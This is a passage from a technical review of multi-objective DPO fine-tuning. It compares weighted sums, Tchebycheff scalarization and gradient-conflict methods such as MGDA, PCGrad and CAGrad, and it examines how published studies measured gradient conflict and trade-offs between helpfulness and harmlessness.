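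These results concern averages over responses, which may not be what a developer cares about. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (1, 0) for a full answer, (0, 1) for a refusal and (0.4, 0.4) for a partial but safe answer. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), both higher than if it always gave the partial answer. With equal weights, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that assigns the three responses equal probability, the best policy gives the full answer 42% of the time, refuses 42% of the time and gives the partial answer 16% of the time.

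A developer who wants the partial answer every time needs a different objective. One option is to score each response by the lower of its two rewards, which ranks the partial answer first. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad would not help, because they also use losses averaged over the data.

### Results from multi-objective reinforcement learning

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of attainable values is convex for problems with finitely many states and actions in which the policy may choose actions at random. Every Pareto-optimal policy in these problems is therefore optimal for some choice of non-negative weights. Researchers in reinforcement learning had long believed that weighted sums miss many Pareto-optimal policies, because the set of attainable values seemed to have an irregular shape.

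They give two reasons why weighted sums still do poorly in practice. One is that most algorithms favour deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which a weighted sum restricted to deterministic policies misses some Pareto-optimal actions. The partial answer in the previous example is missed in the same way. It is Pareto optimal among the three responses, but no weighted sum selects it.

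The other reason is numerical. Without regularization, the front consists of flat pieces whose corners are deterministic policies, and every other point is a mixture of those policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same structure for long-run average costs. Almost every choice of weights leads to a corner. A weighted sum can select points between corners only if its weights are exactly perpendicular to a flat piece, and then all the policies on that piece have the same weighted sum. In the example with three responses and no KL penalty, the policy gives the full answer every time at a helpfulness weight of 0.51 and refuses every time at 0.49.

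Lu and colleagues fix both problems by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The front then curves, each choice of weights has a unique best outcome, and that outcome changes smoothly with the weights. In preference fine-tuning, the KL penalty already has this effect, because

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

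where $H$ is the entropy. The second term acts like an extra reward for responses that the reference model finds likely.

Lu and colleagues found that stronger entropy regularization made training faster and more stable on a simulated hopping robot, but that the strongest setting they tried lowered final performance. A sweep over the weights at a single value of $\beta$ covers only the front for that $\beta$, which is another reason to tune $\beta$.

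### What finite networks change

A language model cannot represent every policy. It builds responses one token at a time, and changing its parameters to alter one response also alters others. Averaging two models' probabilities may give a policy that no setting of the parameters can produce. Lu and Jiang (2026) argue in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that the convexity results, including those of Lu and colleagues, therefore do not simply carry over to language models.

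A restriction can create a dent even with two objectives. Suppose a model has a single parameter $u$ between 0 and 1, and each objective has one preference pair. The model's margin on a pair is its implied reward for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. Let the margins be $u^2$ for objective 1 and $(1-u)^2$ for objective 2.

| $u$ | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
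| 0 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.503 |
| 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.503 |

Raising $u$ always lowers loss 1 and raises loss 2, so every value of $u$ is Pareto optimal. But for any choice of weights, the weighted loss is lowest at $u=0$ or $u=1$. MGDA does not find a compromise either, because with a single parameter the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. It stays wherever it starts, whether at 0.5 or 0.9.

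If fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the log-probabilities of the responses change almost linearly, the DPO losses are nearly convex over the range that training covers, and the Pareto front is unlikely to have large non-convex parts. Whether real runs stay within that range has to be tested empirically.

Published plots of Pareto fronts are limited evidence. *Panacea* (2024), which trains one language model to adapt to different preferences, reports convex fronts on problems with up to ten objectives. But models that exactly minimise weighted sums of losses always form a convex front on a plot of those losses, even if other Pareto-optimal models lie in a dent between them. A large jump in the losses after a very small change in the weights, repeated across random seeds, would be stronger evidence of a dent. Plots of judges' scores or win rates are harder to interpret because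 their shape also depends on how those measures relate to the training losses.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

Even where the front does have a dent, reaching it does not require comparing gradients. Tchebycheff scalarization (also spelled Chebyshev) replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ w_i\big(\mathcal L_i(\theta)-\mathcal L_i^\star\big),$$

where $\mathcal L_i^\star$ is the lowest loss one could hope for on objective $i$. For DPO it can be zero. In the example with one parameter, equal weights now lead to $u=0.5$, and other weights lead to every other compromise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* compares three ways of scalarizing objectives in reinforcement learning and recommends this one because it can reach all Pareto-optimal policies. Another option, which Chen and colleagues list in their review of earlier methods, is to minimise one loss while keeping the others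 below fixed limits.

Each training step uses the value of every loss but the gradient of only one, the objective with the largest weighted gap, so it takes less computation than a step that computes every gradient. However, the update can switch abruptly when another objective becomes the worst. GroupDRO, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues use as a baseline, is a smoother version of the same idea. At each step, it multiplies every objective's weight by a factor that grows with that objective's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

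A method that can reach every Pareto-optimal point in theory may still train poorly. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted Tchebycheff scalarization to explore Pareto-critical points, also called Pareto-stationary points, which may not be Pareto optimal. When Lu and Jiang trained small language models with reinforcement learning for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the weighted sum, Tchebycheff scalarization and MGDA all improved some objectives at the expense of others on certain models. A comparison meant to show the value of conflict resolution on a non-convex Pareto front should still include Tchebycheff scalarization as a baseline.

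### One response pair with opposite labels

When two objectives label a pair in opposite ways, the Pareto front has an exact formula. No cited paper derives it, but it follows from the DPO loss alone.

Let $z$ be the model's margin in favour of the response that objective 1 prefers. The two losses are

$$\mathcal L_1=\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad \mathcal L_2=\log(1+e^{z}).$$

Since $e^{-\mathcal L_1}=\sigma(z)$ and $e^{-\mathcal L_2}=\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, the losses always satisfy

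$$e^{-\mathcal L_1}+e^{-\mathcal L_2}=1.$$

Solving for the second loss gives $\mathcal L_2=-\log(1-e^{-\mathcal L_1})$, whose second derivative with respect to $\mathcal L_1$ is positive, so the front is convex. Every possible model is on this front, including the model before training, so an optimizer can only move the model along it.

As on the serial-killer pair, a weighted sum with weight $w$ on objective 1 is smallest at $\sigma(z)=w$, so each weight between 0 and 1 leads to a different point:

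| Weight on objective 1 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

On contradictory pairs, MGDA and PCGrad stay at the starting point. CAGrad built around the user's weights moves toward the same point as the weighted sum, but in shorter steps, and the cap in CAGrad-Clip makes no difference here. The user therefore has full control over the trade-off with the weighted sum and none with MGDA or PCGrad.

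The formula extends to several contradictory pairs. Let $p_j$ be the probability, implied by the model's rewards, that objective 1's preferred response wins on pair $j$. Then $e^{-\mathcal L_1}$ is the geometric mean of the $p_j$, and $e^{-\mathcal L_2}$ is the geometric mean of the $1-p_j$. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the two ordinary means add up to one, so

$$e^{-\mathcal L_1}+e^{-\mathcal L_2}\le 1.$$

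The two sides are equal only when the model has the same $p_j$ on every pair. If the model can set its margin on each pair freely, these equal cases are the Pareto-optimal outcomes. A sum below one means the model has not reached the Pareto front.

### Checking the formula on a published example

The formula applies to the small DPO problem described earlier, in which Chen and colleagues give weights of 0.05 and 0.95 to two objectives that disagree on both pairs. The model can set each margin freely and starts with unequal margins, so it begins away from the front. The first three columns of numbers below come from Chen and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them using the formula.

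| Method | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss | $e^{-\mathcal L_1}+e^{-\mathcal L_2}$ | Weight on objective 1 that would lead here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.908 | – |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.997 | 0.17 |
| CAGrad-Clip, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.999 | 0.11 |

Rounding the losses to two decimals can change the sum by about 0.005, so within the table's precision, all three methods are on the same front after 100 steps and differ only in their position on it. The lowest possible weighted loss is 0.199, and the plain weighted sum has practically reached it. CAGrad ended about where a weighted sum with a weight of 0.17 on objective 1 would, although the user asked for 0.05.

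After the first step, however, CAGrad-Clip had the lowest weighted loss (0.39, against 0.42 for the weighted sum and 0.44 for CAGrad), because its correction mainly lengthened the step. As the margins on the two pairs become equal, the gradients become exactly opposed and the correction shortens the steps instead, which is why the weighted sum overtakes CAGrad-Clip. The example shows that the cap improves CAGrad, as Chen and colleagues intended, but it gives no reason to prefer either method to a weighted sum trained for 100 steps.

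### What the convergence theorem for CAGrad-Clip guarantees

The methods head for the same place because, as mentioned earlier, any point at which CAGrad-Clip settles is a critical point of $\mathcal L_w$, the loss with the user's fixed weights. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the gradients do not change too abruptly and that the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough. It also gives a rate. After $T$ steps,

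$$\min_{0\le t<T}\big\|\nabla\mathcal L_w(\theta_t)\big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2\,\mathcal L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}.$$

Setting $c=0$ gives the bound for ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum. Any correction makes the bound weaker, by a factor of 1.19 at $c=0.4$ and 2.8 at $c=0.8$, two of the values that Chen and colleagues used for language models. The bound describes the worst case, so training is not necessarily slower by those factors.

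The proof assumes only that the correction is at most $c$ times as long as the weighted gradient. It would also apply to uncapped CAGrad built around the same weights, or to a correction in a random direction, so the theorem does not show that resolving conflict helps.

The proof also shows that the weighted loss falls at every step until its gradient is zero. CAGrad-Clip is therefore unlikely to settle in a dent in the front, since the weighted loss can usually fall further from there. In the example with one parameter and equal weights, it would stay at $u=0.5$ only if it started exactly there. If CAGrad-Clip does better than a weighted sum with the same weights, it probably found a better local minimum, progressed faster or stopped at a different point before converging. Carefully tuning the weighted sum could also produce the last two effects.

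A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, capped CAGrad's guaranteed reduction in the weighted loss at each step is never smaller than uncapped CAGrad's and is usually larger. In the best case, the correction points exactly along the weighted gradient, and the step is the same as gradient descent with a learning rate $1+c$ times as high.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not establish global Pareto optimality and does not cover gradients computed from small batches, which they use in training. The theory also describes plain gradient steps, not Adam.

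### When adaptive weights have a theoretical advantage

The theory is more favourable to adaptive weights when the objectives agree. *Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* (Efroni, Kretzu et al., 2025) studies objectives that share a best solution. The front is then a single point that any positive weights can reach, so methods differ only in how quickly they reach it. Their speed depends on curvature, because gradient descent is slow in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

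Three of their examples show when the choice of weights matters:

- Two losses are each nearly flat in a direction where the other is steep. Their equally weighted sum is steep in both directions, so it converges much faster than either loss alone.
- Only one of many losses is steep in every direction. Equal weights dilute it, and putting all the weight on it is faster.
- The losses are $e^x-x$ and $e^{-x}+x$, which both have their minimum at $x=0$. The first curves more when $x$ is positive and the second when $x$ is negative, so the better choice changes during training.

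Fixed weights are enough in the first two examples, though the second needs very unequal weights. Changing the weights helps only in the third, and even there the equally weighted sum always has at least half the curvature of the better loss.

Efroni and colleagues propose two algorithms. CAMOO chooses weights to maximize the sum's curvature in its flattest direction, which requires second derivatives. PAMOO uses only the gradients, their inner products and the distance of each loss from its minimum. Both provably converge for convex losses that meet some smoothness conditions. PAMOO's guaranteed speed near the solution depends on the curvature there under the best single set of weights. Gradient descent with those weights held fixed would have a similar guarantee, so PAMOO's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing them in advance.

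In a small experiment, Efroni and colleagues trained a two-layer network to reproduce the outputs of another, using three losses that are all minimized when the outputs match. CAMOO and especially PAMOO converged faster than equal weights. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared MGDA-Decoupled with equal weights on a two-parameter example that also has a shared minimum. Neither experiment included tuned unequal weights.

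The guarantees still hold approximately if some solution is nearly optimal for every objective, but contradictory labels rule that out. On the Reddit summaries, where quality and brevity disagree on 60% of the pairs, at least one of the two losses must stay at or above $0.6\times\log 2\approx 0.42$, even though either loss alone could approach zero if the model could fit every pair separately. The theory of Efroni and colleagues applies better to objectives that mostly agree, such as rewards for a correct answer and for a readable format.

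## Do gradients conflict during preference fine-tuning, and does it matter?

The few studies that have measured gradients during DPO mostly found them nearly perpendicular, so PCGrad would have almost nothing to remove. But noise can bring the measured cosine close to zero even when the underlying gradients conflict, and the measured cosine is a weak predictor of whether an objective will get worse.

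Two objectives can conflict in their labels, gradients, or outcomes. Their labels conflict when the preferred response in a pair differs between them. Their gradients conflict when the inner product of the gradients is negative at a given training step. Their outcomes conflict when training on one objective makes the model worse on the other.

### Understanding and generating images

Rao and Rachuri (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*. They applied DPO to the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images (understanding) and produces images (generation). They trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model's frozen weights, on 1,300 pairs of answers and 288 pairs of images.

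Before training, they computed both gradients 200 times, using one preference pair per objective each time. On the 7B model, the cosine similarity between the two gradients averaged −0.0001, with a standard deviation of 0.0029, and was negative in 47.5% of cases. On the 1B model, it averaged −0.003 and was negative in 79.8% of cases.

The gradients differed far more in magnitude than in direction. The generation gradient was about 14 times as large as the understanding gradient on the 7B model and 11 times as large on the 1B model. Rao and Rachuri attribute this mainly to token counts. DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, and Janus-Pro uses 576 tokens for an image but only about 30 to 100 for an answer. The gradients of two text objectives should differ less in magnitude, although refusals are often shorter than full answers.

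### Why PCGrad leaves the imbalance in place

Let $g_U$ and $g_G$ be the understanding and generation gradients, and $\kappa$ the cosine between them. When $\kappa$ is negative, the part that PCGrad subtracts from $g_U$ has length

$$\frac{|g_U\cdot g_G|}{\|g_G\|^2}\,\|g_G\|=|\kappa|\,\|g_U\|,$$

and the part it subtracts from $g_G$ has length $|\kappa|\,\|g_G\|$. At $\kappa=-0.003$ this is 0.3% of each gradient, so the sum of the two projections is practically $g_U+g_G$, which points the same way as the plain average.

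Rao and Rachuri did not test MGDA or CAGrad, but the formulas for these methods give their effective weights for perpendicular gradients with the 7B model's length ratio:

| Method | Normalised weight on understanding |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 |
| PCGrad, at a cosine of −0.003 | 0.51 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.4$ | 0.87 |
| Weights that equalise the two lengths | 0.93 |
| MGDA | 0.995 |

MGDA and CAGrad would thus shift the balance between objectives substantially, even with no conflict to resolve. A fixed weight could do the same if the ratio of gradient lengths stayed steady, and it apparently did. When Rao and Rachuri recomputed length-equalising weights every 50 steps, the understanding weight reached about 0.93 by step 200 and stayed there.

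The next table shows changes from the untrained model, averaged over three seeds. The answer score counts correctly mentioned items, from 0 to 6, and the image score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Training | 7B answers | 7B images | 1B answers | 1B images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| Generation only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
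| Equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| PCGrad | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.48 |
| Weights from gradient lengths | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |
| Weights from response lengths (0.92) | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.69 |
| Fixed weight of 0.93 | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |

On the 7B model, the answer scores have a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to rank PCGrad against the three ways of balancing magnitudes. The training losses separate them better. PCGrad finished at 0.689 and equal weights at 0.693, both close to the starting value of $\log 2$, while the fixed weight of 0.93 on understanding reached 0.578. These totals aren't directly comparable because they weight the objectives differently. But training on generation alone never brought the generation loss below 0.691, so the fixed weight must have lowered the understanding loss to roughly 0.57, compared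 with 0.22 for training on understanding alone.

Balancing magnitudes therefore recovered only a small part of what joint training had lost. Training on understanding alone is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on understanding and 0 on generation, and it scored higher than PCGrad on both measures at both model sizes. Its gain in answers on the 7B model was the only significant one (p = 0.005), but it was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Generation had almost no usable signal, so giving it half the influence on the update mostly added noise, which a sweep of the weights would have shown.

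### How noise shrinks a measured cosine

A cosine of −0.003 looks negligible, but its meaning depends on how noisy the gradients are. A minibatch (the examples used for one training step) gives the gradient of the whole dataset plus noise. With millions of parameters, the noise from two separate minibatches is nearly perpendicular, so it lengthens both gradients without changing their inner product much. Let $r_i$ be the average cosine between gradients of the same objective from two separate minibatches. Then, approximately,

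$$\text{measured cosine}\;\approx\;\sqrt{r_1 r_2}\;\times\;\text{cosine between the full-dataset gradients}.$$

As a check, Rao and Rachuri measured these same-objective cosines on the 7B model and found 0.0405 for understanding and 0.0063 for generation. The square root of their product is 0.016, so the measured cosine would average only about −0.016 even if the full gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions. Dividing the measured cosine of −0.0001 by 0.016 gives an estimate of −0.006 for the full gradients. Allowing for sampling error, the true value is between roughly −0.03 and 0.02, which supports the conclusion that the 7B model's gradients are nearly perpendicular.

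The conclusion is less secure for the 1B model. If the same factor applied there, a measured cosine of −0.003 would correspond to a true cosine of about −0.19, which is a real conflict. The measured value is also too far from zero to be explained by the number of parameters alone. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.0001 for 100 million parameters.

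Larger batches reduce the noise in the gradients. With 64 pairs per batch, the ratio of the measured cosine to the true cosine would rise from 0.016 to about 0.46, so a true cosine of −0.19 would be measured as −0.09. PCGrad uses only the minibatch gradients, so its effect also depends on batch size. At one pair per batch, it would remove less than 2% of each gradient even if the true gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

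The calculation changes when both objectives label the same pairs, because their gradients share the same noise. At the start of DPO, the two objectives' gradients on a pair are identical if their labels match and opposite if they don't. If the gradients of different pairs are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, the cosine between the objectives' gradients is about $1-2s$, where $s$ is the share of pairs with opposite labels. For the Reddit summaries of Chen and colleagues, where the labels disagree on 60% of pairs, the cosine would start near −0.2. Computing the quality and brevity gradients on separate batches of the same data would give a cosine closer to zero.

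*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) used molecular data to test the effect of sharing examples across tasks. When all tasks used the same molecules, gradient cosines correlated at 0.94 with an empirical measure of how the tasks were related. The correlation weakened steadily as the tasks shared fewer molecules.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that overlapping datasets and a large $\beta$ reduce conflict in DPO. But overlap can increase conflict if the labels on shared pairs disagree, and no value of $\beta$ removes the conflict on those pairs.

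### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The closest measurements for these two objectives come from training on them one after the other. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained LoRA adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, first on one objective and then on a second. They tracked the reward margin, which is how much the model's implied reward favours the preferred response, relative to the original model. The first stage shows what training on one objective does to another:

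| Dataset | Trained on | Its own margin | The other objective's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | +0.73 | −0.36 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | +0.93 | −0.51 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | +0.62 | +1.32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | +14.07 | +0.76 |

Opposite labels do not explain this pattern. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with opposite labels in HH-RLHF, and under 1% of the prompts appeared in both datasets, yet training on each objective hurt the other. The two labels on a PKU-SafeRLHF pair can disagree, but training on each objective still raised the other's average margin. However, harmlessness training improved the margin on only 51.4% of the helpfulness pairs.

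In the second stage, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the new and old objectives on a fixed batch. The two were nearly perpendicular in every setting, whether the old objective got worse or better. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin from 0.73 to 0.23. They conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause of such declines, and suggest drift or unequal signal strength instead.

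However, drift is the sum of training steps, and if those steps are small, a margin can fall over a run only if they go against its gradient on average. The helpfulness margin fell by 0.50 while the harmlessness margin rose by 0.97, which would imply a cosine of about −0.5 with plain gradient steps and gradients of equal length. This estimate is crude, since Adam changes the steps and the margins come from held-out pairs, but it suggests that noise in the measured cosines hid a consistent conflict.

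Bhandari and colleagues caution that their evidence covers only the LoRA parameters. LoRA adds a product $BA$ to each weight matrix, with $B$ starting at zero and $A$ at random. At the first step, $A$ has no gradient, and the gradient of $B$ is the full matrix's gradient multiplied by $A^\top$. This multiplication is a random projection, which preserves inner products on average, so early in training the cosine between LoRA gradients is a noisy estimate of the cosine between full gradients for the same matrices. The estimate can become unreliable as training changes $A$ and $B$. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained all the parameters but don't report gradient cosines in their main text. Neither do Chen and colleagues, although both papers use conflict to motivate their methods.

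Gradient conflict can be clearer in other kinds of fine-tuning. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the gradient of a user's training data with that of a safety loss. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 when the user's data contained no harmful examples and fell to −0.16 as the share of harmful examples rose.

Even reversing the preference labels does not exactly reverse the parameter changes over a whole training run. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compared the changes from training on a preference and on its reverse, and found average cosines between −0.47 and −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite changes.

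### When does an objective improve?

Lu and Jiang derived a condition that uses rewards instead of gradients. Suppose training raises a combined score $s$, such as a weighted sum of rewards, without moving far from the current policy $p$. The best small update of size $\eta$ gives each response a new probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$. For small $\eta$ this is about $p(y)\,(1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s))$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. Multiplying by the reward $r_m$ for objective $m$ and summing over responses gives the change in that objective:

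$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m]\;\approx\;\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s).$$

To first order, an objective improves when the covariance between its reward and the combined score, averaged over prompts, is positive. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the covariance on a prompt is positive when responses that earn the reward have a higher average combined score than those that don't.

Their example has two possible responses. Suppose one is a correct but long and unclear solution, with rewards of 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness and clarity. The other is a short, clear, wrong answer with rewards of 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. If both responses start at 50%, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

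$$0.5\times0.5\times(1-0)\times\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac23\right)\approx-0.083.$$

Each update with $\eta=1$ adds 1/3 to the log-odds of the wrong answer:

| Updates | Probability of the wrong answer | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Accuracy collapses while the combined score keeps rising. The weights alone determine which response wins. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.2 on each of the others, the covariance is +0.05 and accuracy rises to 0.55 after one update.

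The gradients in this example conflict because, with two responses, any change that raises accuracy lowers the other two rewards. Lu and Jiang's experiments are more puzzling because the cosines between the gradients of these same three objectives were mostly non-negative throughout training and moved towards zero, yet weighted sums and MGDA still made one or more objectives worse on some models.

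Exact gradients and small steps could not produce that result. If no inner product is negative, the progress of any weighted sum on objective $m$ is

$$g_m\cdot\sum_j w_j g_j\;=\;w_m\|g_m\|^2+\sum_{j\ne m}w_j\,g_m\cdot g_j\;\ge\;0.$$

The decline must have another source, such as noise that hides a small negative cosine, Adam's rescaling, large steps, or differences between training and test prompts. PCGrad could not have prevented the decline at steps where it measured no conflict. Lu and Jiang instead raise an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. The result is an adaptive weighted sum that does not require separate gradients.

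### Does measured conflict predict a benefit from resolving it?

Evidence from multitask learning suggests that gradient cosine predicts outcomes poorly. *ForkMerge* (2023) took one step from the same partly trained model with different task weights, and found no strong correlation between the cosine and harm to the target task. The harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Royer and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues also reported weak links between conflict and performance. But Mueller and colleagues found that tasks with more conflict had sharper loss surfaces and noisier gradients, so conflict affects training even where it doesn't predict the result.

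Where gradients conflict within a model may also matter. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored each attention head (a small component of a language model) by how much its safety and general-ability gradients opposed each other, multiplied by how much general ability relied on that head relative to safety. They then fine-tuned the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring quarter of the heads for safety. On a Qwen model, average general ability fell from 76.9 to 54.8 with the highest-scoring heads, 70.5 with random heads and 73.3 with the lowest-scoring heads. Because the score combines two measures, the experiment does not show how much gradient conflict contributes, and Cai and colleagues consider conflict insufficient to predict damage.

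Hoang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether conflict resolution helps more when gradients conflict more, although they used supervised fine-tuning in eight languages instead of preference data. The cosines between the languages' gradients were often negative and varied widely on Llama-3-8B, while on Qwen3-8B they were positive on average. Compared with training on equal shares of each language, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad raised average scores by 0.9 to 1.6 points on Llama and by 1.1 to 1.4 points on Qwen. The gains were consistent but barely depended on how much the gradients conflicted. The comparison did not include tuned unequal weights.

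With two objectives, the lengths of the gradients are more informative than the angle between them. All three methods follow the direction of the equally weighted sum when the lengths are equal, even under strong conflict, but MGDA and CAGrad can move far from it when the lengths differ, even without conflict. A strongly negative cosine, measured on large batches, does show that a badly weighted sum will harm one of the objectives. Adapting the weights at every step can be better than tuning them once only if the best balance also changes during training, which a single average cosine cannot show.

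## Do the gains reported with DPO survive scrutiny?

The gains reported with DPO survive scrutiny only in part. Chen and colleagues swept the weights of a weighted sum of DPO losses and found that CAGrad-Clip gave better trade-offs on every model they tried. However, they tuned a setting of their own method and left the learning rate at its default. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared MGDA-Decoupled only with equal weights, and the gap is small enough to be sampling error.

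Two other studies combine DPO with a gradient conflict resolution method. Rao and Rachuri, whose experiments with images and text appear in the previous section, found no detectable advantage for PCGrad. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains all its models with CAGrad-Clip, so its results cannot show whether that method beats a weighted sum.

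| Study | Settings tried for the weighted sum | Settings tried for the conflict resolution method | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five weights | The same five weights, and a radius $c$ chosen for each type of model | None reported |
| Vári-Kakas and colleagues | Equal weights only | One configuration | None reported |
| Rao and Rachuri | Equal weights and three ways of balancing the objectives | PCGrad has no settings of its own | Three seeds |
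| Vu and colleagues | No weighted sum | Equal weights, $c=0.5$ | None reported |

### How Chen and colleagues tested CAGrad-Clip

Chen and colleagues call the combination of DPO and CAGrad-Clip RACO. They tested it on three pairs of objectives:

| Objectives | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and conciseness of Reddit summaries | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probabilities that the model gives to 2,000 held-out pairs of summaries |
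| Quality and faithfulness of Reddit summaries | The same two | Two small judge models, on summaries of 2,000 posts |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, a safety dataset | Instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B | A reward model and a cost model released with the data, plus GPT-5.1 as a judge |

The weighted sum used the same weights as RACO, which were 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 in most of these experiments. This sweep can show whether RACO only reaches a different point on the same Pareto front.

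The other baseline was AMoPO, a 2025 method that also trains on one preference loss per objective without a reward model. According to Vári-Kakas and colleagues, it balances the objectives using measures of the model's confidence in its generated text.

### A weighted sum of rewards

Neither paper tested MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues proposed and compared with a baseline of weighted DPO losses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues excluded it because it needs extra reward models. Chen and colleagues instead tested AMoPO, as the strongest method of that type.

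MODPO adds up rewards instead of losses. The best policy for a weighted sum of two rewards satisfies $\beta\log\rho(x,y)=w_1r_1(x,y)+w_2r_2(x,y)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for $r_1$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss on objective 1's preference pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\left[\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}-w_2\big(r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big)\right]\right)$$

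The reward $r_2$ comes from a model trained beforehand on objective 2's pairs.

A weighted sum of rewards and a weighted sum of losses can disagree when the labels conflict. Suppose the full answer in the serial-killer pair has a helpfulness reward 1 point higher than the refusal's and a harmlessness reward 6 points lower. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the weighted reward favours the refusal by $0.2\times6-0.8\times1=0.4$, so the ideal policy ranks the refusal first with 60% probability. The weighted sum of losses depends only on the pair's two labels, and it pulls the model towards ranking the full answer first with 80% probability.

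On safety data, where some responses are far worse than others, a weighted sum of rewards may therefore be the better baseline. If RACO is safer than weighted DPO losses at a high helpfulness weight, this weakness in the baseline could explain part of the difference.

### What an outer front means for quality and conciseness

On the Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues report that RACO had the outermost Pareto front for quality and conciseness on both models. When the weights were unequal, AMoPO and the weighted sum generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

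A gain on both objectives seems odd when 60% of the pairs have opposite labels, but it follows from how the measure works. For each objective, Chen and colleagues average the following quantity over the held-out pairs:

$$m=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Let $a$ be its average over the pairs on which the two labels agree. Let $b$ be its average over the other pairs, using the quality label. Swapping the two responses turns $\sigma(z)$ into $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, so the average for the conciseness label on those pairs is $1-b$. If 60% of the held-out pairs have opposite labels, as in the full dataset, then

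$$m_{\mathrm{qual}}=0.4a+0.6b,\qquad m_{\mathrm{conc}}=0.4a+0.6(1-b),\qquad m_{\mathrm{qual}}+m_{\mathrm{conc}}=0.6+0.8a.$$

Changing $b$ only trades one score for the other. For example, with $a=0.7$, both scores are 0.58 at $b=0.5$, while $b=0.7$ gives 0.70 for quality and 0.46 for conciseness. The front moves outwards only when $a$ rises. At $b=0.5$, raising $a$ to 0.8 increases both scores from 0.58 to 0.62.

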